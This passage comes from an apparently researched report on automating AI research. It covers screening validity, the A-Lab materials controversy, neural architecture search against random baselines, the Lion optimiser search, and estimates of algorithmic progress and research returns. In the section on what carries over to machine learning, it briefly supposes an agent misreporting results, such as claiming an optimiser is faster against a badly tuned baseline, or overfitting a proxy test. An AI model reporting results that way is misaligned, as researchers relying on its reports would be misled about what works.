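The other assumption is that all the trials happen in one batch. If researchers can build on each winner, and new variants scatter as widely around it as the old ones did around the average, the gains add up. At a validity of 0.5, ten rounds of ten trials would then gain 7.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 for a single round of 100. Gains in real fields will usually be smaller, since improvements get harder to find. Even so, automation may help more by shortening each round than by adding trials to it.

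### When intelligence can replace trials

So far the researcher has picked variants blindly. A good scientist, or a capable agent, can often guess which ones will do well before testing any. Cunningham argues that the value of such guesses depends on the landscape, his term for how quality varies across the space of possible ideas.

In a random landscape, knowing the quality of one idea doesn't help you predict the quality of any other. Cunningham puts the search for new viruses or planets in this category, where the only thing to do is keep looking. In a rugged landscape, similar ideas have similar quality but distant ones are unrelated, so a simple rule for extrapolating from the nearest results does about as well as any other method. In a regular landscape, a hidden pattern connects results that look far apart, and someone who works out the pattern can predict the quality of untried ideas.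 Intelligence has a large effect only in regular landscapes. Cunningham's examples of these are protein folding, discovering candidate drugs and optimising algorithms.

In the best-of-N formula, a prediction is a test that takes almost no time or resources. The landscape limits the prediction's validity, which would be zero in a random landscape. Suppose an agent ranks 1,000 ideas with a validity of 0.3. Before anyone runs an experiment, its first choice will on average be 0.97 standard deviations better than a random idea. Matching that by testing randomly picked ideas would take about two dozen experiments with a validity of 0.5.

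Cunningham argues that good predictions from AI are valuable even when each check is expensive, as with drugs and the pretraining of language models, because they reduce the number of checks needed. He contrasts this with a common view, which he attributes to Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis of Google, that AI is useful only where people can check its ideas cheaply. Cunningham is right, provided there are data from which to learn the pattern. Scannell, in an essay that predates today's agents, expected only modest near-term gains from AI in drug discovery because of this requirement. There are plenty of good data on how molecules bind to proteins, but the data on which mechanisms help patients with poorly understood diseases are bad, partly because they come from the same invalid models. A single field can therefore be regular at one step and close to random at the next. Cunningham assigns fields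 to landscapes by judgement, so his list doesn't settle how regular machine learning is.

### The A-Lab

In materials science, researchers have automated the analysis of results as well as the experiments. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. They gave it 58 target compounds predicted by calculation to be stable. Software trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other software then identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, the way its crystals scatter X-rays. When a recipe failed, an algorithm could propose another. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 compounds in 17 days of continuous operation, more than two a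 day.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues went through the products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was a new material. They found the software's analysis of the diffraction patterns unreliable. The predictions were also flawed because they assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal. In real crystals, elements often share positions, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known disordered materials.

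Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That is a reasonable defence of the robots, which ran hundreds of syntheses with little help, but not of the claim of 41 new compounds. The A-Lab made powders quickly but was much worse at identifying them, so its success rate was only as reliable as an automated test that the critics had good reason to distrust.

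### What carries over to machine learning

Small training runs in machine learning are likewise inexpensive but imperfect proxies, and running more of them doesn't make them more valid. An agent that both runs the experiments and analyses the results could repeat the A-Lab's mistake, for example by reporting that an optimiser is faster when the baseline had a bad learning rate.

However, machine learning researchers can measure validity much more easily. Scannell and Bosley point out that medical researchers cannot try a large number of candidates in both laboratory models and people, so estimates of validity in medicine are at best educated guesses. A machine learning developer can test the same dozen methods at a small scale and a larger one and calculate the correlation between the results. The large runs are expensive, but they take weeks or months, while a drug may take over a decade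 to get from the laboratory to approval. Agents can also help design better small-scale tests, and the arithmetic above suggests that this could be worth more than running the existing tests a hundred times as often.

Clinical trials have no real counterpart in machine learning. A drug company has to recruit patients, protect them and wait to see whether they get better, and faster screening does not shorten any of this. A machine learning developer also does not need a regulator's permission to switch optimisers. Trials and regulation must explain some of the hundredfold fall in drug productivity, but Scannell notes that researchers have not ranked the many proposed causes well enough, so it is unclear how much of the fall would remain without these two obstacles.

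The "better than the Beatles" problem applies only partly to machine learning. A new optimiser has to beat a well-tuned AdamW, just as a new antidepressant has to beat a cheap generic. But a better optimiser, cleaner data and a more efficient architecture can often be combined in the same model, so success with one still leaves a reason to work on the others, whereas a cure for a disease largely ends the market for new drugs to treat it.

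## Automated search in machine learning before language-model agents

Long before 2025, machine learning researchers automated one step of their work, trying many variants. Their programs chose settings, network designs and even training rules, and ran thousands of trials without human intervention. These programs could not read a paper or debug their own code, but they are the closest precedent for having agents run the experimental loop, and other researchers have checked the programs' results unusually carefully.

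### How a search works

A search starts with a search space, which people define and which contains every variant that the program can try. In hyperparameter search, each variant is a combination of hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate. In neural architecture search, each variant is an architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections in a network.

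A proposal rule picks the next variant to try. It may work through a fixed list, draw at random or use earlier results to predict which variants will score better. The program then evaluates the variant, usually with a proxy experiment that trains a small model or stops training early, because full training would take too much compute. At the end the program selects the variants with the best scores, and researchers train the best one at full size.

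### Hyperparameter search

People used to choose hyperparameters by hand, which works well when they can run only a few trials. Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that clusters and GPUs, the graphics chips used for training, had made many more trials possible, and that several recent records in image classification had come from better settings of existing methods.

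The standard automatic method was grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared it with choosing each combination at random. On neural networks, random search found models as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time. Bergstra and Bengio explain that this is because most hyperparameters hardly matter. If only the learning rate matters out of six hyperparameters, a grid with three values of each takes 729 runs but tests only three learning rates, while 729 random trials test 729.

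Bergstra and colleagues had found random search unreliable for deep belief networks, an early kind of deep model. Methods that used past results to choose the next trial did significantly better on them. Random search became the natural baseline for judging such methods, but many researchers who later searched for architectures skipped the comparison or made it too easy to win.

### Neural architecture search

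In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a program to design image classifiers. The program searched over networks of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image to detect patterns. For each layer, the program chose one of four filter heights, four widths and four numbers of filters, and decided which earlier layers to connect to it. Even ignoring the choice of connections, there are about 10^27 possible designs for a 15-layer network.

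The proposal rule was a small neural network, the controller, which designed other networks one choice at a time. The software built each proposed network, trained it on 45,000 images from a standard collection called CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on another 5,000. It then adjusted the controller to make the choices behind above-average networks more likely. The team trained 12,800 networks in total, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the duration as two weeks, which comes to about 11,000 GPU-days.

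The best design misclassified 4.47% of test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which made the network five times larger and cut the error to 3.65%. A comparable network designed by people had reached 3.74%, and a more refined version had reached 3.46%. The search roughly matched the best human work, though people had also chosen the kinds of layer and placed some of them.

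Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of an older type of language model. Their best model reached a perplexity of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, compared with 66.0 for the previous record. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. By 2019 other researchers had reached 57.3 with the LSTM, a human-designed cell from 1997, using better training methods and fewer than half as many parameters.

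### Comparisons with random search

By then, architecture search needed far less compute, mainly because of weight sharing. The program trains one large network that contains every candidate architecture, then scores each candidate with the shared weights instead of training it separately. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, roughly estimate that this cut the time needed to evaluate one image classifier from four GPU-hours to under a minute.

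Li and Talwalkar suspected that the elaborate rules for proposing architectures looked good partly because the baselines were weak. The paper on ENAS, a leading method, had compared it with a single random architecture, and the paper on its rival DARTS had compared it with at most 24. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing power as DARTS. One version, which used early stopping, trained hundreds of random architectures briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. Another used weight sharing.

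| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline from the DARTS team | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5, then 56.5 in a second run | 2.92% on average over six runs |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% (best result) |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |

DARTS did slightly better than weight-sharing random search on images, but on text one run of the random search beat DARTS and the other did worse. The two runs differed only in their random seeds, which determine chance events such as a network's starting weights, yet their results were further apart than those of ENAS and DARTS. The best perplexity in Li and Talwalkar's comparison, 54.4, came from a model designed by people. They also found that none of 12 recent architecture-search papers from leading conferences came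 with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random sampling, an even weaker baseline than random search. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random search, which tests many random architectures and keeps the best, from random sampling, which takes one without testing any. Yang and colleagues used five image datasets and trained the random networks in the same way as each method's own. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched networks did worse than the average random one.

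The search space explains much of this. People had built so much knowledge into the popular DARTS space that almost every architecture in it performed well, so searching it could add little. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the space, and all of them scored between 96.2% and 97.6% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. By the best-of-N arithmetic used above for drug screening, even a perfect test of 1,000 of these networks would find one only about 0.75 points better than average. Changing how the networks were trained made a difference of over three points, though part of this came from longer training and larger networks.

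The evaluations were also too noisy to separate candidates this close together. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, about a quarter of all pairs swapped places in the ranking. Changing the depth of the networks reordered them about as much, a serious problem for methods that search with shallow networks and then build deep ones. Li and Talwalkar had earlier seen a similar reversal among four networks found by DARTS, where the best after 100 passes through the data was the worst after 600.

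However, clever search has beaten random search in some experiments. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, tried larger and harder search spaces and found realistic tasks where efficient search gave substantial gains over random search. Zoph and Le's controller had also beaten random search in their own test on text. A good proposal rule should matter more when good variants are rare, as they were in the search that produced Lion.

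### Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) found the optimiser Lion through an automated search over short programs built from 45 mathematical functions, with no limit on length. To gauge the difficulty of the problem, they first tried more than two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was still much worse than AdamW.

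The researchers then used evolution, starting with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. At each step the software picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and changed the copy by inserting, deleting or altering a line. The new program replaced the oldest. Each test trained a small model for at most 20 minutes on one of Google's older TPU chips. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about 90% were equivalent to earlier ones and needed no new test. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days.

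The winners often did well only on the small tasks. As a search went on, scores on those tasks kept rising while performance on a task about 500 times larger began to fall. This happened early in half of 50 searches. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on larger tasks, first ten times the size of the original and then a hundred times. Only programs that beat the baseline at one size went on to the next. The full-size tasks could still be over 10,000 times larger than the original. They then simplified the winner by hand, removing several functions that made no difference.

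The resulting optimiser, Lion, is simpler than AdamW. It keeps a running average of recent adjustments and uses only the average's sign, so every parameter moves by the same amount. It needs less memory than AdamW, and in some image tests it matched AdamW with a third to a fifth of the training compute. Google uses it in the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. For language models, the advantage depended on scale. Lion trained models of 336 million parameters about 1.5 times as fast as AdamW on two small datasets. But with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), Chen and colleagues found no difference in perplexity between Lion and a standard optimiser, although the models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on language tasks.

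The advantage of the human-designed optimisers that Wen and colleagues tested similarly shrank as models grew. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, recommends testing search-found rules especially carefully across model sizes. The search found a useful rule that people had missed, but the larger runs were needed to establish where it would work.

### Published improvements that did not transfer

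Improvements found by human researchers can also fail outside the setting where they were first tested. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested over 40 published variants of the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They trained the variants in one codebase with the same settings, and the standard version had around 223 million parameters. Most variants didn't meaningfully improve performance.

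The changes that helped were mostly small, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had developed them in that same codebase. Replacing the standard normalisation step with a simpler one, for example, improved both quality and speed. One of the failures was the Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary search produced from the original Transformer. It had a worse pretraining loss and ran more slowly, though it did better on one set of language tasks. Swish, an activation function also found by search, did not improve the loss by itself. Combined with a human-designed gate to form SwiGLU, it gave one of the best results, but the gate did almost as well with a human-designed activation function.

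Bugs probably don't explain the failures, since six inventors checked the code for their own techniques and all confirmed it was correct. Unsuitable settings are a more plausible explanation. Narang and colleagues argue that a really useful change should work without retuning, and they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant without matching the ordinary Transformer. One variant can't settle this, and the test may have been unfair to some of the others. But *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) reports the same overall result with newer changes and a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

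Narang and colleagues also measured how well pretraining perplexity predicted performance on later tasks. The rank correlation was 0.87 for language understanding, 0.80 for summarisation and 0.69 for question answering. These correlations are high by the standards of the drug-screening examples, but the variants included some very bad ones, which are easy to rank. Perplexity is presumably less useful for ranking variants of similar quality, and the 2026 paper treats it as unreliable.

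### Karpathy's objection to the comparison

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits and tests the training code of a small language model. Some critics said he had merely rediscovered AutoML, the general name for this kind of automated search (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Karpathy replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet.

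He is right about Zoph and Le's search space, since no number of trials with their set of filter sizes could have produced a Transformer or a new optimiser. But freedom to write code is only part of an agent's advantage. Lion's search space already contained an unlimited number of programs, and random search found nothing good in it. An agent that knows the literature can propose plausible changes from the start, and might need far fewer trials than evolution did. However, the literature is a less reliable guide if most published improvements don't transfer.

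Karpathy's argument doesn't apply to the evaluation step. In his post, which Garry's List reproduces, each trial is a complete training run that lasts exactly five minutes and is scored by validation loss. A better proposer can still overfit this test, and may do so sooner. Karpathy's plan for large laboratories is to have agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones, much as Chen and colleagues did with their funnel. His agent's improvements carried over to a larger model, though that model was still fairly small.

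It is also unclear how much of the improvement required an agent. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes the agent's discoveries as fine, interacting adjustments that Karpathy had missed in months of tuning by hand. Conventional hyperparameter search can find many adjustments of this kind, so a fair comparison would be between the agent and a well-run search with the same computing budget, rather than between the agent and manual tuning.

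## Estimates of the returns to research effort in machine learning

Machine learning has no record of progress comparable to the chip industry's transistor counts, because developers have trained each generation of models with both better methods and far more computing power. To estimate r, the returns to research, researchers must first work out how much of the improvement came from better methods, then compare it with the growth in research effort. Both steps are uncertain, and published values of r fall on either side of 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

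### Algorithmic progress as what compute leaves unexplained

Suppose a company trains a model with four times as much compute as it used last year, and that matching the result with last year's methods would have taken twelve times as much as it used last year. Extra compute explains a factor of four, and the remaining factor of three counts as algorithmic progress. Like total factor productivity in economics, algorithmic progress is whatever the measured inputs don't explain. But nobody trained a model with last year's methods and twelve times the compute, so researchers have to estimate how good it would have been.

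Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its size and the amount of text it learns from:

loss = L₀ + a/N^x + b/D^y

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. L₀ is the error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Ho and colleagues then replaced N with N·e^(pt) and D with D·e^(qt), where t is the year of publication. If p is positive, a model of a given size performs like a larger one from an earlier year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate p + q.

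Ho and colleagues fitted versions of this equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using published scores on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7-fold a year, which later papers usually round to 3. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain. They warn that their data contain no direct example of a gain even half that size.

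The residual includes anything that improves scores without adding parameters or text, such as cleaner text and more favorable test procedures. Methods improved as budgets grew, which makes their effects hard to separate. The equation assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods in a given year, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill of METR has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI.

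### From three times a year to ten

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured performance by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an agent completes half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They estimated that algorithms improved by a factor of 3.5 a year. In their model, algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute and extra research labour can't speed it up, so their estimate can't be used to test whether agents would accelerate progress.

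Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This covers all training, including post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. It is a judgement based on several studies, some of which track the least compute a model needs to reach a chosen level of performance. These comparisons can be very misleading when few models are available. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute, which implies a gain of more than 200 million times a year. Comparing models over a longer period gives a more sensible estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

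Part of the gap between 3 and 10 comes from the wider definition. Early reasoning models matched the results of about ten times as much pretraining compute on some science and mathematics tests, a gain that a study of pretraining alone leaves out. Recent progress may also have been faster. However, companies train their models to do well on the kinds of test these studies use, so some of the measured gain may not carry over to other work.

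### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead of analysing published scores. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period to measure how much compute each one saved. Most changes to the Transformer's components, optimiser and training schedule gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM with a Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement because the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate improvements that an agent reports could overstate the total gain in the same way.

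To explain the rest of the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss.

This happens when the two architectures' losses fall at different rates. If the avoidable loss of an LSTM trained with compute C is a·C^(−u), and that of a Transformer is b·C^(−v), then the Transformer can match the LSTM with less compute by a factor of

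gain = (a/b)^(1/v) · C^(1 − u/v)

If u equals v, the gain is the same at every scale. If u is three quarters of v, the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, so the same invention gives ten times the gain when training uses 10,000 times as much compute. The smaller changes to the Transformer since 2017 appear to give the same gain at every scale, because together they barely affected the slope.

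A better rule for allocating compute produced another gain that depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and others advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into bigger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and others showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones.

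When the estimates are extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold, and everything else about 2.6-fold. Together they give a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, the two innovations that depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain in logarithms. With a tiny budget of 10^16 arithmetic operations, the total gain is only about 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues quote slightly higher annual rates from this work, 1.5 at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier.

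These totals are fragile. According to Epoch AI, the largest LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the result for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Ho, discussing the paper's earlier figures, quotes a total of over 20,000 at a somewhat larger budget. Few people have tuned LSTMs for modern training, and better settings might narrow the gap. But the general finding is plausible, since other researchers had already found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech modelling.

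The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the measured progress is zero. Nobody has invented anything new, and the apparent progress over LSTMs comes entirely from spending more on training.

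### How much of the progress is better data

Better training data may explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Ho takes this argument mainly from Beren Millidge, who points out that developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages and now train them on heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. Companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for agents.

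Some known gains are large. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Copying a stronger model also helps a company catch up more than it helps the leader move ahead, because the leader has no stronger model to copy.

The statistical evidence doesn't settle how much of the progress came from data. Ho and colleagues attribute more of the efficiency gains to better use of data than of parameters, but they can't distinguish the effect of better text from that of algorithms that learn more from the same text. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls even the finding that data mattered more weak, since small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse it. Some studies that try to exclude copied models and synthetic text still find very fast progress.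 Gundlach and colleagues note that the developers of one recent dataset claim a tenfold gain, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

Data probably matters more for recent progress. Models improved over the year before Ho's essay without much growth in training compute, and gains that require scale do not easily explain that improvement. Automated experimentation could benefit, because agents can filter text, write practice problems and check answers. But a company that buys better data from human experts has also increased its research inputs, so counting only its staff and chips will overestimate the returns to research.

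### Estimating r for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r by fitting the Jones law of motion to several kinds of software. The simplest method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, gives only a rough estimate. Better methods need a record of how efficiency and effort changed over time, and computer chess was the only software field in the study that had one.

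The chess program Stockfish is open source, and its developers test each proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses records of these tests to estimate r. It converts each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measures effort by the number of tests. The estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so values from about 0.5 to 1.1 are plausible. Efficiency has risen by about 78% with each doubling of the rate of testing. This case is especially relevant here because the input is experiments rather than people.

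For the other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing in each field. They used Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of possible values for the law's parameters and giving more weight to those that fit the data. Because there is only one growth rate to fit, the estimate depends heavily on the starting range. The table gives the central values that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports from this work.

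| Field | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computing time for a given playing strength | 0.8 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Computing time | 1.1 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Computer vision | Training compute | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90% interval) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of practice needed | 1.6 | Not significantly above 1 |
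| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Computing time | 3.5 | Not significantly above 1 |

Forethought cites a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that suggests r is at least as high for language models as for computer vision. The researchers trust the chess estimate most because it has the best data. It is also the only estimate below 1.

### A worked estimate for language models

One can also estimate r for language models from inputs that Cunningham and colleagues have collected. They calculate the growth of research effort by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown by a factor of two to three a year, and the supply of AI chips by about 3.3. Salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Taking 2.5 for staff, and assuming that experiment compute grows as fast as the chip supply and accounts for the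 other two thirds,

growth in effort = ⅓ · ln 2.5 + ⅔ · ln 3.3 ≈ 1.10

This growth rate is about ln 3, or 1.10, so research effort has roughly tripled every year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, r is 1.10/1.10 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. The table gives r for the other estimates of progress.

| Measure of progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort triples yearly |
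|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training methods, very small budgets | 1.3 to 1.5 times | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Architecture and training methods, 2023 budgets | 2.1 to 2.5 times | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Pretraining, from text-prediction scores | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Algorithms, from the length of agents' tasks | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All training, Ho's best guess | 10 times | 2.1 |
| All training, ends of Ho's 80% interval | 2 and 50 times | 0.6 and 3.6 |

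The answer depends almost entirely on the choice of efficiency estimate. The calculation also combines recent growth in effort with progress mostly from before 2023, and it leaves out spending on data and on running agents. Adding inputs that grow faster than average would lower r. This matters most for the last two rows because they include post-training and gains from data.

### Problems with the inputs and outputs

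Companies' staff and chips are probably too narrow a measure of the effort behind language models, because academics and researchers in neighbouring fields also contribute ideas. Stockfish, a chess engine, shows how much these contributions can matter. Its efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers adopted neural networks, but the number of tests on Stockfish doesn't include the work that made neural networks useful.

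Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures of effort often grow much faster than broad ones in a young field, because they start from a lower base. If the relevant effort for language models doubled every year instead of tripling, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would give an r of 1.6 instead of 1.0. Counting papers includes work that never influences a leading model and leaves out the growth of experiment compute.

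The output data are also limited. An average growth rate can't show whether progress got harder as efficiency rose, which is what the exponent β in the law of motion is meant to measure. Researchers therefore have to assume that efficiency and effort both grew steadily for long enough that the ratio of their growth rates equals r. If effort has recently started to grow faster and progress hasn't caught up yet, the ratio will understate r. Ho and colleagues found a pronounced change in the rate of progress around the start of 2017 but little change in other years, though they could have missed smaller changes because of limits in their data.

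Even with a proper record over time, it can be hard to show that research effort matters. Erdil and colleagues say that often no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This can happen even if research is useful, because many explanations fit equally well when efficiency and effort both rise smoothly for years.

### Adjustments up and down

In the Forethought essay, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept that the estimates are rough and try to correct for what they leave out. Gains from better post-training and from techniques for running models faster add to those from better pretraining, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Software progress also gives models new abilities that efficiency doesn't measure, which they think could plausibly double r again. Their adjusted range for r is about 1 to 4.

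They then lower the estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which agents do the research but hardware stays fixed. Past researchers had more compute for experiments every year, and some of the progress credited to them may have depended on it. Each increase in scale may also have made a new set of easy improvements available. With fixed hardware, agents would have to keep searching the same set.

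The two upward factors and the downward one are all judgements, so the final range is better read as an informed opinion than as a measurement. Eth and Davidson have noted that earlier estimates of r assumed efficiency triples each year, which Ho now thinks is too low. Raising the assumed gain from 3 to 10 times a year roughly doubles r if the estimate of effort stays the same. But Ho also thinks that existing models count gains from larger training runs as gains from research, and on balance he considers a software-driven explosion less likely than he did before.

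### Research at a fixed scale

Suppose efficiency triples every year, but half of this growth, in logarithms, comes from training with more compute using existing methods. New research then raises efficiency by a factor of only about 1.7 a year, and the r in the worked estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Ten times as many agents running experiments would speed up the growth that comes from more compute only if they made training budgets grow faster. More experiments at a fixed scale would therefore achieve less than the historical record suggests.

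Scale dependence also makes good ideas harder to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation that is transformative in a large model may look modest in a small one, or even make it worse. An agent that tests thousands of ideas on small models and keeps the winners could discard such innovations. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good at small scale but not at large scale.

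However, the historical pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so developers had good reason to favour methods that would improve larger models and ignore those that wouldn't. If compute stopped growing, they would look for different methods and might find more of them. Ho doubts that large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, because somebody would probably have found them already. This argument is weaker if the best-funded teams weren't looking. But academics with small budgets have always wanted such methods, and many of the methods they proposed did not work in other settings.

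Some evidence suggests that progress can be substantial even when the target stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithmic progress with cutting the time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a speedup of about 2.5 times a year, much faster than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the smallest budgets. Better data may account for part of the speedup, and people who optimise for one fixed target can find tricks that work only for that target. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that progress would nearly stop if training budgets stopped growing.

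### Experiments that could narrow the range

More analysis of published scores is unlikely to resolve these disagreements, because most of the estimates rely on the same few models and growth rates. Ho suggests in the Epoch AI essay that researchers repeat the tests of individual innovations at much larger scales, measure progress in post-training, and study how a shortage of compute affects discovery. A company could study the effect of compute by randomly assigning teams different compute budgets and comparing the improvements they find. Training old and new architectures on both old and new datasets would show how much of the progress came from data.

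These experiments would replace some of the assumptions behind r with measurements, but only a few companies can afford the most informative ones. Testing whether an improvement still works at frontier scale takes roughly as much compute as training a frontier model.

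## How far computing power for experiments limits the pace

A company that gives its researchers thousands of agents still has to run their experiments on the chips it has. If those chips are already busy, new experiments have to wait. Agents may be able to learn more from each experiment, but researchers disagree about how far this can make up for a shortage of chips.

### Where the computing power goes

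AI companies spend only a small part of their R&D compute on the final training of released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on running its models for users. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training run for each model released over roughly a year. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The final runs together cost an estimated $500 million, about a tenth of R&D compute spending.

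In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models.

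Besides experiments, the other 80 to 90% includes generating training data and training models that the companies never released. Spending overstates how much computation the experiments do. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during research, between runs or after a job fails. Agents that restart failed jobs can recover some of this lost time.

These shares show that companies consider experiments worth a lot of money, but not what would happen if the companies had far more researchers and the same chips.

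### A formula for labour and compute

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

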